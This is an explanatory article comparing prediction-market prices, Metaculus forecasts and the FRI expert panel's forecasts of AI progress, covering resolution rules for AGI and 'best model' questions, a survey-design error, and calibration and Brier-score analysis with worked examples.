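# Market prices and calibrated probability forecasts of AI progress

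## Background: where the numbers about AI progress come from

Published numbers about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) are either market prices or probability forecasts. Traders set the prices by buying and selling claims on what will happen, and readers treat the price of a claim as the probability of the event. Forecasters state their probabilities without trading. News coverage of AI reports both as percentages, even though they come from very different processes.

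Four kinds of source supply most of these numbers. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade on future events with real money. Manifold runs the same sort of market in play money. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and involves no trading at all. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies prediction, surveys a standing group of specialists about once a month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. (Investors also look for expectations about AI in share prices and bond yields, but nobody set up those markets to answer a question about AI.)

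### How an event contract works

People on Kalshi and Polymarket trade event contracts, which pay one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. The price of a contract therefore lies between $0 and $1. International Business Times UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms* gives the usual reading, that a price of $0.70 implies a probability of roughly 70 per cent.

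Suppose a contract pays out if a certain company has the top-ranked AI model on 31 December, and "Yes" costs 30 cents. A trader who buys 100 contracts spends $30. If the company comes top she collects $100, a profit of $70, and if it doesn't she loses her $30. Whether she should buy depends on what she believes. If she puts the chance at 40 per cent, her expected profit is 0.40 × $70 − 0.60 × $30, which comes to $10. At a belief of 30 per cent the same sum gives zero and she has no reason to trade. At 20 per cent she would do better buying "No", which costs about 70 cents and pays a dollar if the company fails to come top. (Fees shave something off all of these figures.)

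Her purchase also changes the price. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offers to sell, so a run of buyers pushes the price up until the remaining traders no longer think "Yes" is cheap. Larger bets move the price more, so wealthy or confident traders influence it more than cautious ones. At any moment there is a highest price that someone will pay and a lowest price at which someone will sell. The chance that people quote is usually the midpoint between them, which can change with any order, at any hour.

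She doesn't have to wait for December either. If "Yes" rises to 45 cents in September, she can sell and make a profit of 15 cents a contract, no matter who finishes first. So some traders are betting on what other traders will think next month, which is slightly different from forecasting AI.

Kalshi operates in the United States under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, while Polymarket spent most of its history offshore and has since opened an American venue. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) points out that traders select themselves and bet on what they expect, whereas a poll samples voters and asks them what they want. Some traders have inside information. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, according to Asterisk (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column (January 2026) argues that insider trading hurts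 the other traders but should make the price more accurate for people who only read it.

A contract pays traders according to its resolution rule, which specifies the observable fact that decides the question, who checks it and when. Kalshi's staff apply the rule, while Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency.

### Play money and plain probabilities

Manifold works like the real-money prediction markets, but its users bet in a play currency. Prices move with each bet, and good forecasters gain a bigger balance and some standing on the site. People may take less care when no money is at stake. But users can write their own questions, which neither of the big real-money platforms allows. This matters for AI because many questions that interest researchers would never attract enough bettors to be worth listing on Kalshi.

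Metaculus users enter probabilities, which they can revise later, instead of buying contracts. The site combines the entries into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Accurate forecasters mostly earn points and a place on the leaderboard, though some tournaments offer cash prizes. The median changes when users submit or update forecasts, so it can shift within hours of big news or stay the same for weeks if nobody returns.

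A trader who agrees with the current market price has no reason to trade, so the market does not record her opinion. On Metaculus she can enter her forecast, and it counts like anyone else's.

### The expert panel

LEAP is an invitation-only panel whose surveys began in June 2025. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that lists risks from advanced AI among its focus areas, recommended $1,071,000 over two years to create it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. FRI sought experts whom a policymaker would consult, such as heavily cited authors, technical staff at the leading laboratories and think-tank researchers. It also surveys 60 superforecasters, people selected for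 their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

An expert receives $166.67 for each completed survey, whatever the answers, and can also win prizes for accuracy. FRI scores yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Under this rule, panelists get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A panelist who believes 40 per cent and reports it has an expected score of 0.40 × 0.6² + 0.60 × 0.4² = 0.24. If she exaggerates to 70 per cent, her expected score worsens to 0.40 × 0.3² + 0.60 × 0.7² = 0.33. Like the trader who buys at 30 cents, she does best by acting on what she believes, but she doesn't need anyone to take the other side. The incentive is weakest for the questions that get the most attention, since FRI can't score a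 forecast about 2040 until then.

FRI usually summarises the experts' answers with the median, so that half of the experts gave a higher figure and half a lower one. It first reweights the answers so that the mix of respondents matches the group it invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28 per cent of respondents but only 14 per cent of those invited. Staff of top AI laboratories made up 8 per cent of respondents and 18 per cent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting barely changed the results, so these imbalances probably had little effect, but reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

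A median does not show how much forecasters disagree. The median expert put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous unsolved Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at 60 per cent. A quarter of the panel said 81 per cent or more, and another quarter said 30 per cent or less. A contract price of 60 cents would not show this disagreement either, but a market would combine the views differently. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 10, 20, 20, 60 and 70 per cent. Their median is 20 per cent and their average is 36 per cent. If they traded with one another, the price would depend on how much each of them staked, and a rich optimist could hold it well above 36 cents.

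Compared with a market, the panel looks weakest on speed. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a survey about once a month, but each one has mostly new questions, and FRI plans to repeat its recurring questions only once a year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) describes the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the time horizon measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. That was more than four-fifths of the gain experts had expected by December,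 and traders in an open market could have responded to it the same afternoon.

The panel, however, can forecast outcomes that are decades away and depend on a condition. For its tenth survey, in June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under different speeds of AI progress. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives median expert answers of 1.65 million if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Few traders would be likely to tie up money until 2050 on a conditional question like this.

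### How much of the trading concerns AI

Very little of the trading on prediction markets is about AI. Kalshi and Polymarket's two venues handled $19.46 billion of trades in one week in late September 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026). Astral Codex Ten put sport at 81 per cent of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37 per cent of Polymarket's in January 2026, and Asterisk puts Kalshi's share nearer 90 per cent. Trading on elections comes in bursts. Traders put more than $2.5 billion through Kalshi's markets on the 2026 midterms and about $700 million through Polymarket's, according to International Business Times UK.

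The best-known AI contracts are on which company will have the best model on a given date, usually according to a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Asterisk found $25 million of trading on these contracts. That looks too low, or at least incomplete, because Polymarket's market for the end of January 2026 alone drew $29.0 million, according to a copy of its listing on Accrue. Even the larger figure is about 0.15 per cent of the trading in that one September week. Volume is also a poor guide to how much traders knew. Of the $29.0 million, $7.5 million was traded on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also builds AI models, whose contract ended up worth nothing.

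A second group of contracts concerns the AI companies as businesses. After Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, traders on Polymarket put $6 million into a contract on when it would list and about $3 million into one on its closing market value. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* puts the total across all such contracts in the tens of millions. These prices may reflect investors' appetite for AI, but they are weak evidence of what the models can do.

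Contracts for less popular dates attract very little trading. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*, a tracking page from late July 2026, shows related contracts for the same date, with Google at 12 cents on $1,400 of trading and OpenAI at 9 cents on $194. Placeholder entries named "Company B" and "Company D" stood at 50 cents with no trading, presumably because that is the midpoint between zero and a dollar. Read as probabilities, these prices would make an unnamed company about four times as likely as Google to have the best model. According to HR NEWS, the Congressional Research Service says prices can be read as probabilities when markets are liquid, meaning they have plenty of buyers and sellers. Many AI contracts are much less liquid than that.

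A writer in Asterisk is even harsher about the AI markets. He thinks their quality is too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. He runs a company that sells AI-generated forecasts and used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus, so he has a stake in the comparison. But readers can judge his complaint about very short deadlines and a ranking by popular vote without having to trust him.

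### Prices in the news

Despite this, the press still reports prices as probabilities. In January 2026 Astral Codex Ten complained that most news sources ignored prediction markets. By the midterms in November, Kalshi had partnerships with CNN and CNBC, CNN was running a ticker of Kalshi odds, and Polymarket was working with Dow Jones. Coverage of AI also presents prices this way. In late 2025 *Prediction markets*, an item in the AI newsletter The Deep View, reported that Polymarket gave Google a 74 per cent chance of having the best AI model at the end of March, and 65 per cent at the end of June. A sentence like that leaves out how much money was behind the price and what "best" meant.

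Market prices are easy to compare wrongly with expert forecasts. LEAP's experts expected that generative AI would assist 8 per cent of American work hours in 2027. On a play-money market for the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, the most prominent number is 38 per cent, but this is the probability that the share will fall between 5 and 10 per cent. The probability of a share below 5 per cent is another 14 per cent. Together these make 52 per cent, so the market's median is just under 10 per cent of work hours, less than two percentage points above the experts' forecast.

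When a market and a panel give different numbers for AI progress, one of them may be wrong, or they may measure different things. Most pairs of numbers about AI are hard to reconcile because they differ at once in the question asked, the date, the people who answered and what those people stood to gain.

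## What the questions about AI literally ask

Two numbers about AI are comparable only if they concern the same event, date and condition. The resolution rule sets the event and the date. A condition is something forecasters must assume when they answer, such as "if the technology arrives before 2100". Headlines tend to omit all of these details, especially when they mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work.

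Someone can think, without contradicting herself, that there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will outperform most professionals by 2030 and a 75 per cent chance that some company will claim to have such an AI by then. But if a newspaper reports both figures as "the odds of AGI by 2030", they look like forecasts from two people who disagree sharply.

### The best model at noon on 31 December

Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out on the company whose model ranks highest on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at noon, Eastern Time, on 31 December. If the site is down then, the market stays open until it comes back. Visitors to the Arena put a question to two unnamed models, read both answers and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, so traders are forecasting what the Arena's visitors will prefer at one moment. Nobody checks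 whether the winning model can do research or write software, and a company gets no credit for a stronger model that isn't on the leaderboard.

The margins between the top models are small. A note on a related market, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31*, puts the top four American laboratories within roughly 25 Elo points of one another on leaderboards of this kind. A lead of *d* Elo points means winning a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the contests, so with a 25-point lead, visitors would prefer the leader's answer to its rival's about 54 per cent of the time. Even on that margin, the contract pays the leader's backers a dollar and everyone else's nothing.

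Visitors also tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. The Arena offers an optional adjustment for length and formatting, called style control, and Polymarket has run markets both with and without it. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* reproduces the rule for 30 November 2025, which has style control off. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces the rule for a month later, which has it on. Google won both markets. But if style control changes which company ranks first, two companies could each have the "best" model at the same time under different markets' rules.

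In both of those editions, Polymarket broke exact ties by alphabetical order, so Google would have beaten xAI, and Alibaba would have beaten every other company listed. For the end of 2026, Polymarket compares leaderboard rank first, then the score, including decimals that the site doesn't display, and uses alphabetical order only if companies are still tied.

The word "by" can matter more than any of this. In the related market, a company only has to reach first place, alone or tied, at some point by 31 December. In May 2026 Polymarket had Google at 77 per cent, OpenAI at 40 and xAI at 21, and the fourteen prices on the page added up to 249 per cent. A total above 100 makes sense because several companies can hold first place at different times, though some of the excess comes from companies like Alibaba, priced at 9 per cent with no trading. Only one company can win the contract for noon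 on 31 December, and Google's price for that was 12 cents on Orrery's page in late July. The two Google prices are two months apart, and neither had much money behind it. Even on the same day, however, the "by" price should be at least as high, since a company that is top on 31 December has also reached the top by then.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two questions about general AI that people often quote, and both replace the phrase with a list of tests. The easier one now has "weakly general AI" in its title. It used to go by plain AGI, as in the older copy Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, although its author thought that his tests set a somewhat lower bar than another question on the site. A single system has to:

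- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize for chatbots;
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can only interpret by using common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
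- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left. But he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, and the rule requires one system to pass everything. The rule also allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. Developers train their models on large parts of the internet, which presumably contain more than that, and they seldom publish the details. The question could stay open long after most people would call the AI of the day weakly general, because no laboratory chooses to train its model on the Atari game under the required conditions.

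The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's play-money copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the criteria in full. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from written instructions. Finally, it must average 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions covering many subjects, and solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

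Manifold's copy also requires at least 75 per cent in every exam subject. That condition no longer appears in the text that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* saved in February 2026, so anyone who forecast under the old wording and never updated was answering a slightly stricter question than the present one. This probably changes the median very little.

The requirement to pass every test matters more. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four tests an 80 per cent chance of being passed by 2030. If they all depend on the same progress and would be passed together, the chance of passing all four is also 80 per cent. If they are independent, it is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Failing one hard test is enough to disqualify a system, so one that did all the world's office work but couldn't build the model car would not count.

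In late October 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The harder question had a median of 8 November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. Both medians have moved a good deal over the years. A quarter of the probability on the easier question was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated, but such a forecast can also be reasonable, because the question resolves to the day when someone first publicly describes the winning system, and the judges may only recognise that system later.

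Manifold's copy of the harder question showed an expected year of 2036, though the date of that reading is unknown. This is about six years later than Metaculus's figure, but it doesn't necessarily mean Manifold's forecasters were more cautious, because Manifold's figure is an average and Metaculus's is a median. A small probability on the 2080s makes an average years later while barely changing a median.

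Medians from separate questions can't generally be added together. Metaculus has a third question, on how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, with a median of 28.1. Adding this to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system, which is absurd. Also, only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the question about the first general AI system.

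### Bets on an announcement

Kalshi's traders can bet on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. According to *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a copy of the listing on Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that carries Kalshi's markets, the company has to state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases like "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't qualify. Because the payout depends on the statement, a company could trigger it with a false claim, or prevent it by not announcing AGI it had achieved.

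In June 2026 the prices were 64 per cent for an announcement before 2029, 71 per cent before 2030 and 73 per cent before 2031. These prices imply that if 2028 ended without an announcement, the chance of one in 2029 would be 19 per cent (7/36). If 2029 also passed without one, the chance in 2030 would be 7 per cent (2/29). This decline is strange for a technology that keeps improving. It is easier to understand if an announcement is a publicity decision, since companies inclined to make the claim would probably make it early. Thin trading in the later contracts might also explain it.

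A narrower Kalshi market covers OpenAI alone, and Kalshi checks the outcome with OpenAI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows April 2026 prices of 15 per cent for AGI before 2027, 26 per cent for before 2028 and 44 per cent for before 2030. Polymarket has a contract on nearly the same event, an OpenAI announcement before 2027. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* puts its price at 12 per cent in early June. On Polymarket, approved users propose the outcome based on news reports, and the holders of a cryptocurrency vote if someone disputes it.

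These last two prices are comparable, except that they are about two months apart. If an announcement was equally likely on any day, a 15 per cent chance in April would have shrunk to 12 or 13 per cent by early June without any news, because less of the year remained. So the two groups of traders seem to have agreed. Metaculus' question for the year before, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI*, resolved to "No".

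### What LEAP's experts said about AGI

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

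This standard is far more demanding than either Metaculus question in most ways, though it leaves out robots. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a different definition that requires AI to beat the *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Panelists presumably answered the longer version, but someone quoting the result could use either definition.

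The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that the panel would agree before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. The summary "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore leaves out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

### From a conditional date to a chance by 2030

The published figures don't include a chance of AGI by 2030, but it is possible to derive a rough one:

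chance by a date = chance before 2100 × chance by that date, given that it happens before 2100

Among experts, the conditional chance was 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.80 gives unconditional chances of 20, 40 and 60 per cent. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057, halfway between the last two dates and seven years later than the conditional median.

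No figure has been published for 2030, so the estimate depends on how the first 25 per cent is spread between the survey in May 2026 and the end of 2039. The end of 2030 is 4.6 years into that 13.6-year period, or 34 per cent of the way through. If the spread is even, the conditional chance by then is 0.34 × 0.25 = 8.5 per cent, and the unconditional chance is 0.80 × 8.5 per cent, or about 7 per cent. It may be more realistic to assume that the yearly chance starts near zero and rises steadily. The total then grows with the square of the time elapsed, which gives an unconditional chance of 0.80 × 0.34² × 0.25, or about 2 per cent. However the 25 per cent is spread, the unconditional chance by 2030 can't exceed the 20 per cent for 2039.

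The calculation makes some further assumptions:

- "By 2039" means by the end of that year, and the same goes for 2030. A deadline of "before 2030" would remove a year and cut the 7 per cent to about 5.
- Nobody put any probability on dates before the survey.
- One typical expert holds both the median probability and the median dates. In a real panel, the median of everyone's products can differ from the product of two medians.

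The third assumption probably matters most. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in LEAP's early forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A typical expert's quartiles leave out most of that disagreement. Averaging every expert's full forecast would probably put more weight on very early dates, and could raise the chance by 2030 well above 7 per cent.

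With the dates lined up, the remaining differences are easier to see.

| Source | What has to happen by the end of 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi traders, June 2026 (Solflare) | Some company announces that it has AGI | 73% |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | One system passes all four tests, including the model car | Just over 50% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AI meets its standard for non-physical work | About 2% to 7%, as derived above |

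All three numbers could be well calibrated. One person could believe all three, because a company can announce AGI long before it has a system that would satisfy LEAP's panel. The table is not good evidence that traders are more optimistic about the technology than experts are.

### The 23 per cent that wasn't a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute has mixed up two questions. In its survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues treated these percentages as probabilities when they reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. They compared this with predictions from the heads of AI laboratories, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between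 2026 and 2029.

A vote share differs from a probability. An analyst who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the LEAP survey, noticed the problem, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* worked out how far apart the answers could be.

In a simplified version of the argument, an expert believes there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She thinks that 85 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20 per cent will choose it even if it doesn't. She should expect a share of 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or 35 per cent. That is also her best answer under the squared-error scoring that LEAP used. If LEAP had scored by absolute error, her best answer would have been 20 per cent, because she sees a 77 per cent chance that progress won't be rapid.

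An expert's real probability is also hard to infer from her answer. If an expert with the same view of the panel answered 23 per cent, her real probability of rapid progress would be only (23 − 20)/(85 − 20), or about 5 per cent. If she expected 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was true and 10 per cent when it wasn't, the same answer would imply 16 per cent. The survey didn't collect the information needed to tell these cases apart.

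It is also unclear whether the experts answered the question as written. The question was three and a half pages long, and titotal reports that one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, while the Metaculus median for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Panelists who expected less still had to choose "slow", so the answers don't show whether they expected modest progress or almost none.

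The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings because each had other evidence behind it. titotal accepted this and noted that the problem affected one question out of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, which made it an obvious one for readers to quote.

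### Why anyone writes questions this way

The researchers asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. In that case nobody could score a direct forecast, but anyone could count the panel's votes. Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say separates his opinion from his forecast, and the researchers can reward him if the forecast is accurate.

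The same defence applies to the stranger market rules, such as breaking a tie for best AI model by alphabetical order. This is a poor way to identify the best model, but traders need to know who gets paid. A question like "will AI be transformative by 2030?" is closer to what most people care about, but two honest judges could resolve it in opposite ways. Forecasters could then never establish a track record on such questions, so readers could not tell whose probabilities to trust.

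A narrow question can still be important. In the same survey as the AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's results can show which group was closest, decades before anyone could score a forecast of AGI in 2050. But they won't settle what AI will do outside software, which readers still have to infer for themselves.

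Some of the rules seem strict but also leave plenty of room for judgement. Both Metaculus questions can resolve on a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers, without a public demonstration. If there is a dispute over the weakly general question, its author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. For the harder question, Metaculus staff decide whether a Turing test was well designed. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting how a few people will interpret the rules.

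titotal's proposal for LEAP was to ask for both kinds of answer. Panelists would first give their own probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress, which nobody may ever be able to score. They would then give the chance that each scenario gets the most votes from the panel, and the share of the panel they expect to agree with them if they turn out to be right. Researchers could score the second and third answers, and they would no longer have to guess the first from a predicted vote share.

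## Calibration, and how forecasters of AI have scored

Comparing one forecast with its outcome doesn't prove much about the forecaster. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. They may have badly misjudged AI, or they may be well calibrated and this was one of the roughly 1 in 43 such events that happen. Telling these apart takes many forecasts and a way to score them together.

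### What calibration is and isn't

Calibration is the match between stated chances and outcomes. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 20 per cent of the events she puts at 20 per cent happen, and so do about 70 per cent of the events she puts at 70. The word describes a set of forecasts. A lone forecast of 20 per cent has no frequency to match, because its event either happens or doesn't, so nobody can call it calibrated or miscalibrated. (The exceptions are 0 and 100 per cent, which a single outcome can refute.)

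Accuracy is how close forecasts came to what happened, and FRI uses one measure of it, the Brier score, for its panel. Calibration improves accuracy, but so does discrimination, which means giving high chances to things that happen and low chances to things that don't. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues compared superforecasters with regular forecasters. The superforecasters could separate events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as the others could 60 days ahead. This large difference in discrimination doesn't show whether either group was well calibrated.

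A forecaster is confident if her probabilities are close to 0 or 100 percent, or if she gives a narrow range when she predicts a number. Readers can see how confident she is before the outcomes are known. She is overconfident if she turns out to be wrong more often than her forecasts implied.

### Ten invented forecasts

Suppose Ruth answers ten yes-or-no questions about AI. She gives five of the events a 20 per cent chance, and one of them happens. She gives the other five an 80 per cent chance, and three of them happen. She leaned the right way on seven questions, with a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04 each, and the wrong way on three, with a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64 each. The ten squared errors add up to 2.20, so her Brier score, which is their average, is 0.22.

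To see where the 0.22 comes from, put her forecasts into groups by the chance she stated. Call the stated chance *p*, the share of events in the group that happened *q*, and the share that happened across all ten questions *b*. This last number is the base rate, here 40 per cent. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

- Calibration error is the average of (*p* − *q*)². Ruth's 20 per cent group was exactly right, and her 80 per cent group was 20 points too high, so she gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.
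- Discrimination is the average of (*q* − *b*)². Her groups came true 20 and 60 per cent of the time, each 20 points from the base rate, which gives 0.04.
- Base uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It depends only on the questions, and it is largest when half of the events happen.

Statisticians usually call the calibration error "reliability" and the discrimination term "resolution". *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula one group at a time. If a forecaster gives every event in a group probability *p*, and a fraction *q* of them happen, her average squared error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This expands to *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*, and adding and subtracting *q*² gives (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the calibration error. The second is the error that would remain if she had stated exactly *q*, because some events in the group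 happen and others don't. Averaged over all the groups, the second term equals base uncertainty minus discrimination, so it is smaller when the forecaster sorts events into groups with very different frequencies.

Three more people answer the same ten questions. Owen agrees with Ruth about which events are likely but is more confident. Ines says 40 per cent every time. Paul leans the right way on all ten questions, but only slightly.

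| Forecaster | Stated chances | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% five times, 80% five times | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Owen | 5% where Ruth said 20%, 95% where she said 80% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Ines | 40% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Paul | 60% for the four events that happened, 40% for the other six | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Ines is perfectly calibrated, since 40 per cent of the events happened, but her constant forecast doesn't show which events were more likely. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that constant forecasts can be perfectly calibrated but never have any resolution. Her score equals the base uncertainty, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) recommends as the benchmark that a useful forecaster should beat. Ruth beats it, but Owen doesn't, although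 he knows as much as Ruth about which events are likely, because his extra confidence worsens his score by more than his knowledge improves it.

Paul has the best Brier score and the worst calibration, so a low Brier score doesn't prove good calibration, though people often assume it does. His forecasts are also the most valuable of the four, because a reader who knew his habits could treat his 60% forecasts as near-certainties.

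Ines knows the base rate in advance, an advantage she wouldn't have in real life. AI questions have no natural base rate, because the share of "will AI do this by that date?" questions that resolve yes depends heavily on whether their writers tend to ask about easy things or hard ones.

### How many questions a verdict takes

Only three of Ruth's five 80 per cent forecasts came true, but this is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer out of five about 26 per cent of the time. Her overall calibration error of 0.02 isn't evidence against her either. With five forecasts in each group, luck alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster a larger average error of 0.2 × 0.8/5 = 0.032.

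Smaller calibration errors take more questions to detect. If a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 20 per cent on each of *n* questions, the observed frequency typically differs from 20 per cent by √(0.2 × 0.8/*n*), which is 13 percentage points for ten questions and 4 points for a hundred. Suppose instead that the events she puts at 20 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time. A test with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly judging a calibrated forecaster to be miscalibrated would need about 140 resolved questions, all forecast at 20 per cent, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting her error. If the true frequency is 25 per cent, it would need more than 500. Very few people have made that many forecasts about AI at every level of probability, let alone had them resolve.

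Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is easier, but a small gap can still be due to chance. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about 93 per cent of the time. Wilson doesn't list even the professionals' 8.9-point lead in late 2024 as significant. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly warns that the results of its own comparison of AI systems and superforecasters, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, could shift as more questions resolve.

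These calculations also assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are, because one better training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and reading within the same year. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones for judging a forecaster's average error. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine independent ones, and adding more questions cannot raise that number above ten.

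### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They forecast 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

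Language models did much better than either group expected on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The Olympiad gold was an even bigger surprise.

| Outcome reached | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
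| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark score, each percentage is presumably the chance of a result at least as high as the one reached, since the chance of any exact score is close to zero. On that reading, a calibrated forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 over many questions, with an average near 50. If the four questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would average 9.7 per cent or less in about one tournament in a thousand, and 24.6 per cent or less in about one in 25.

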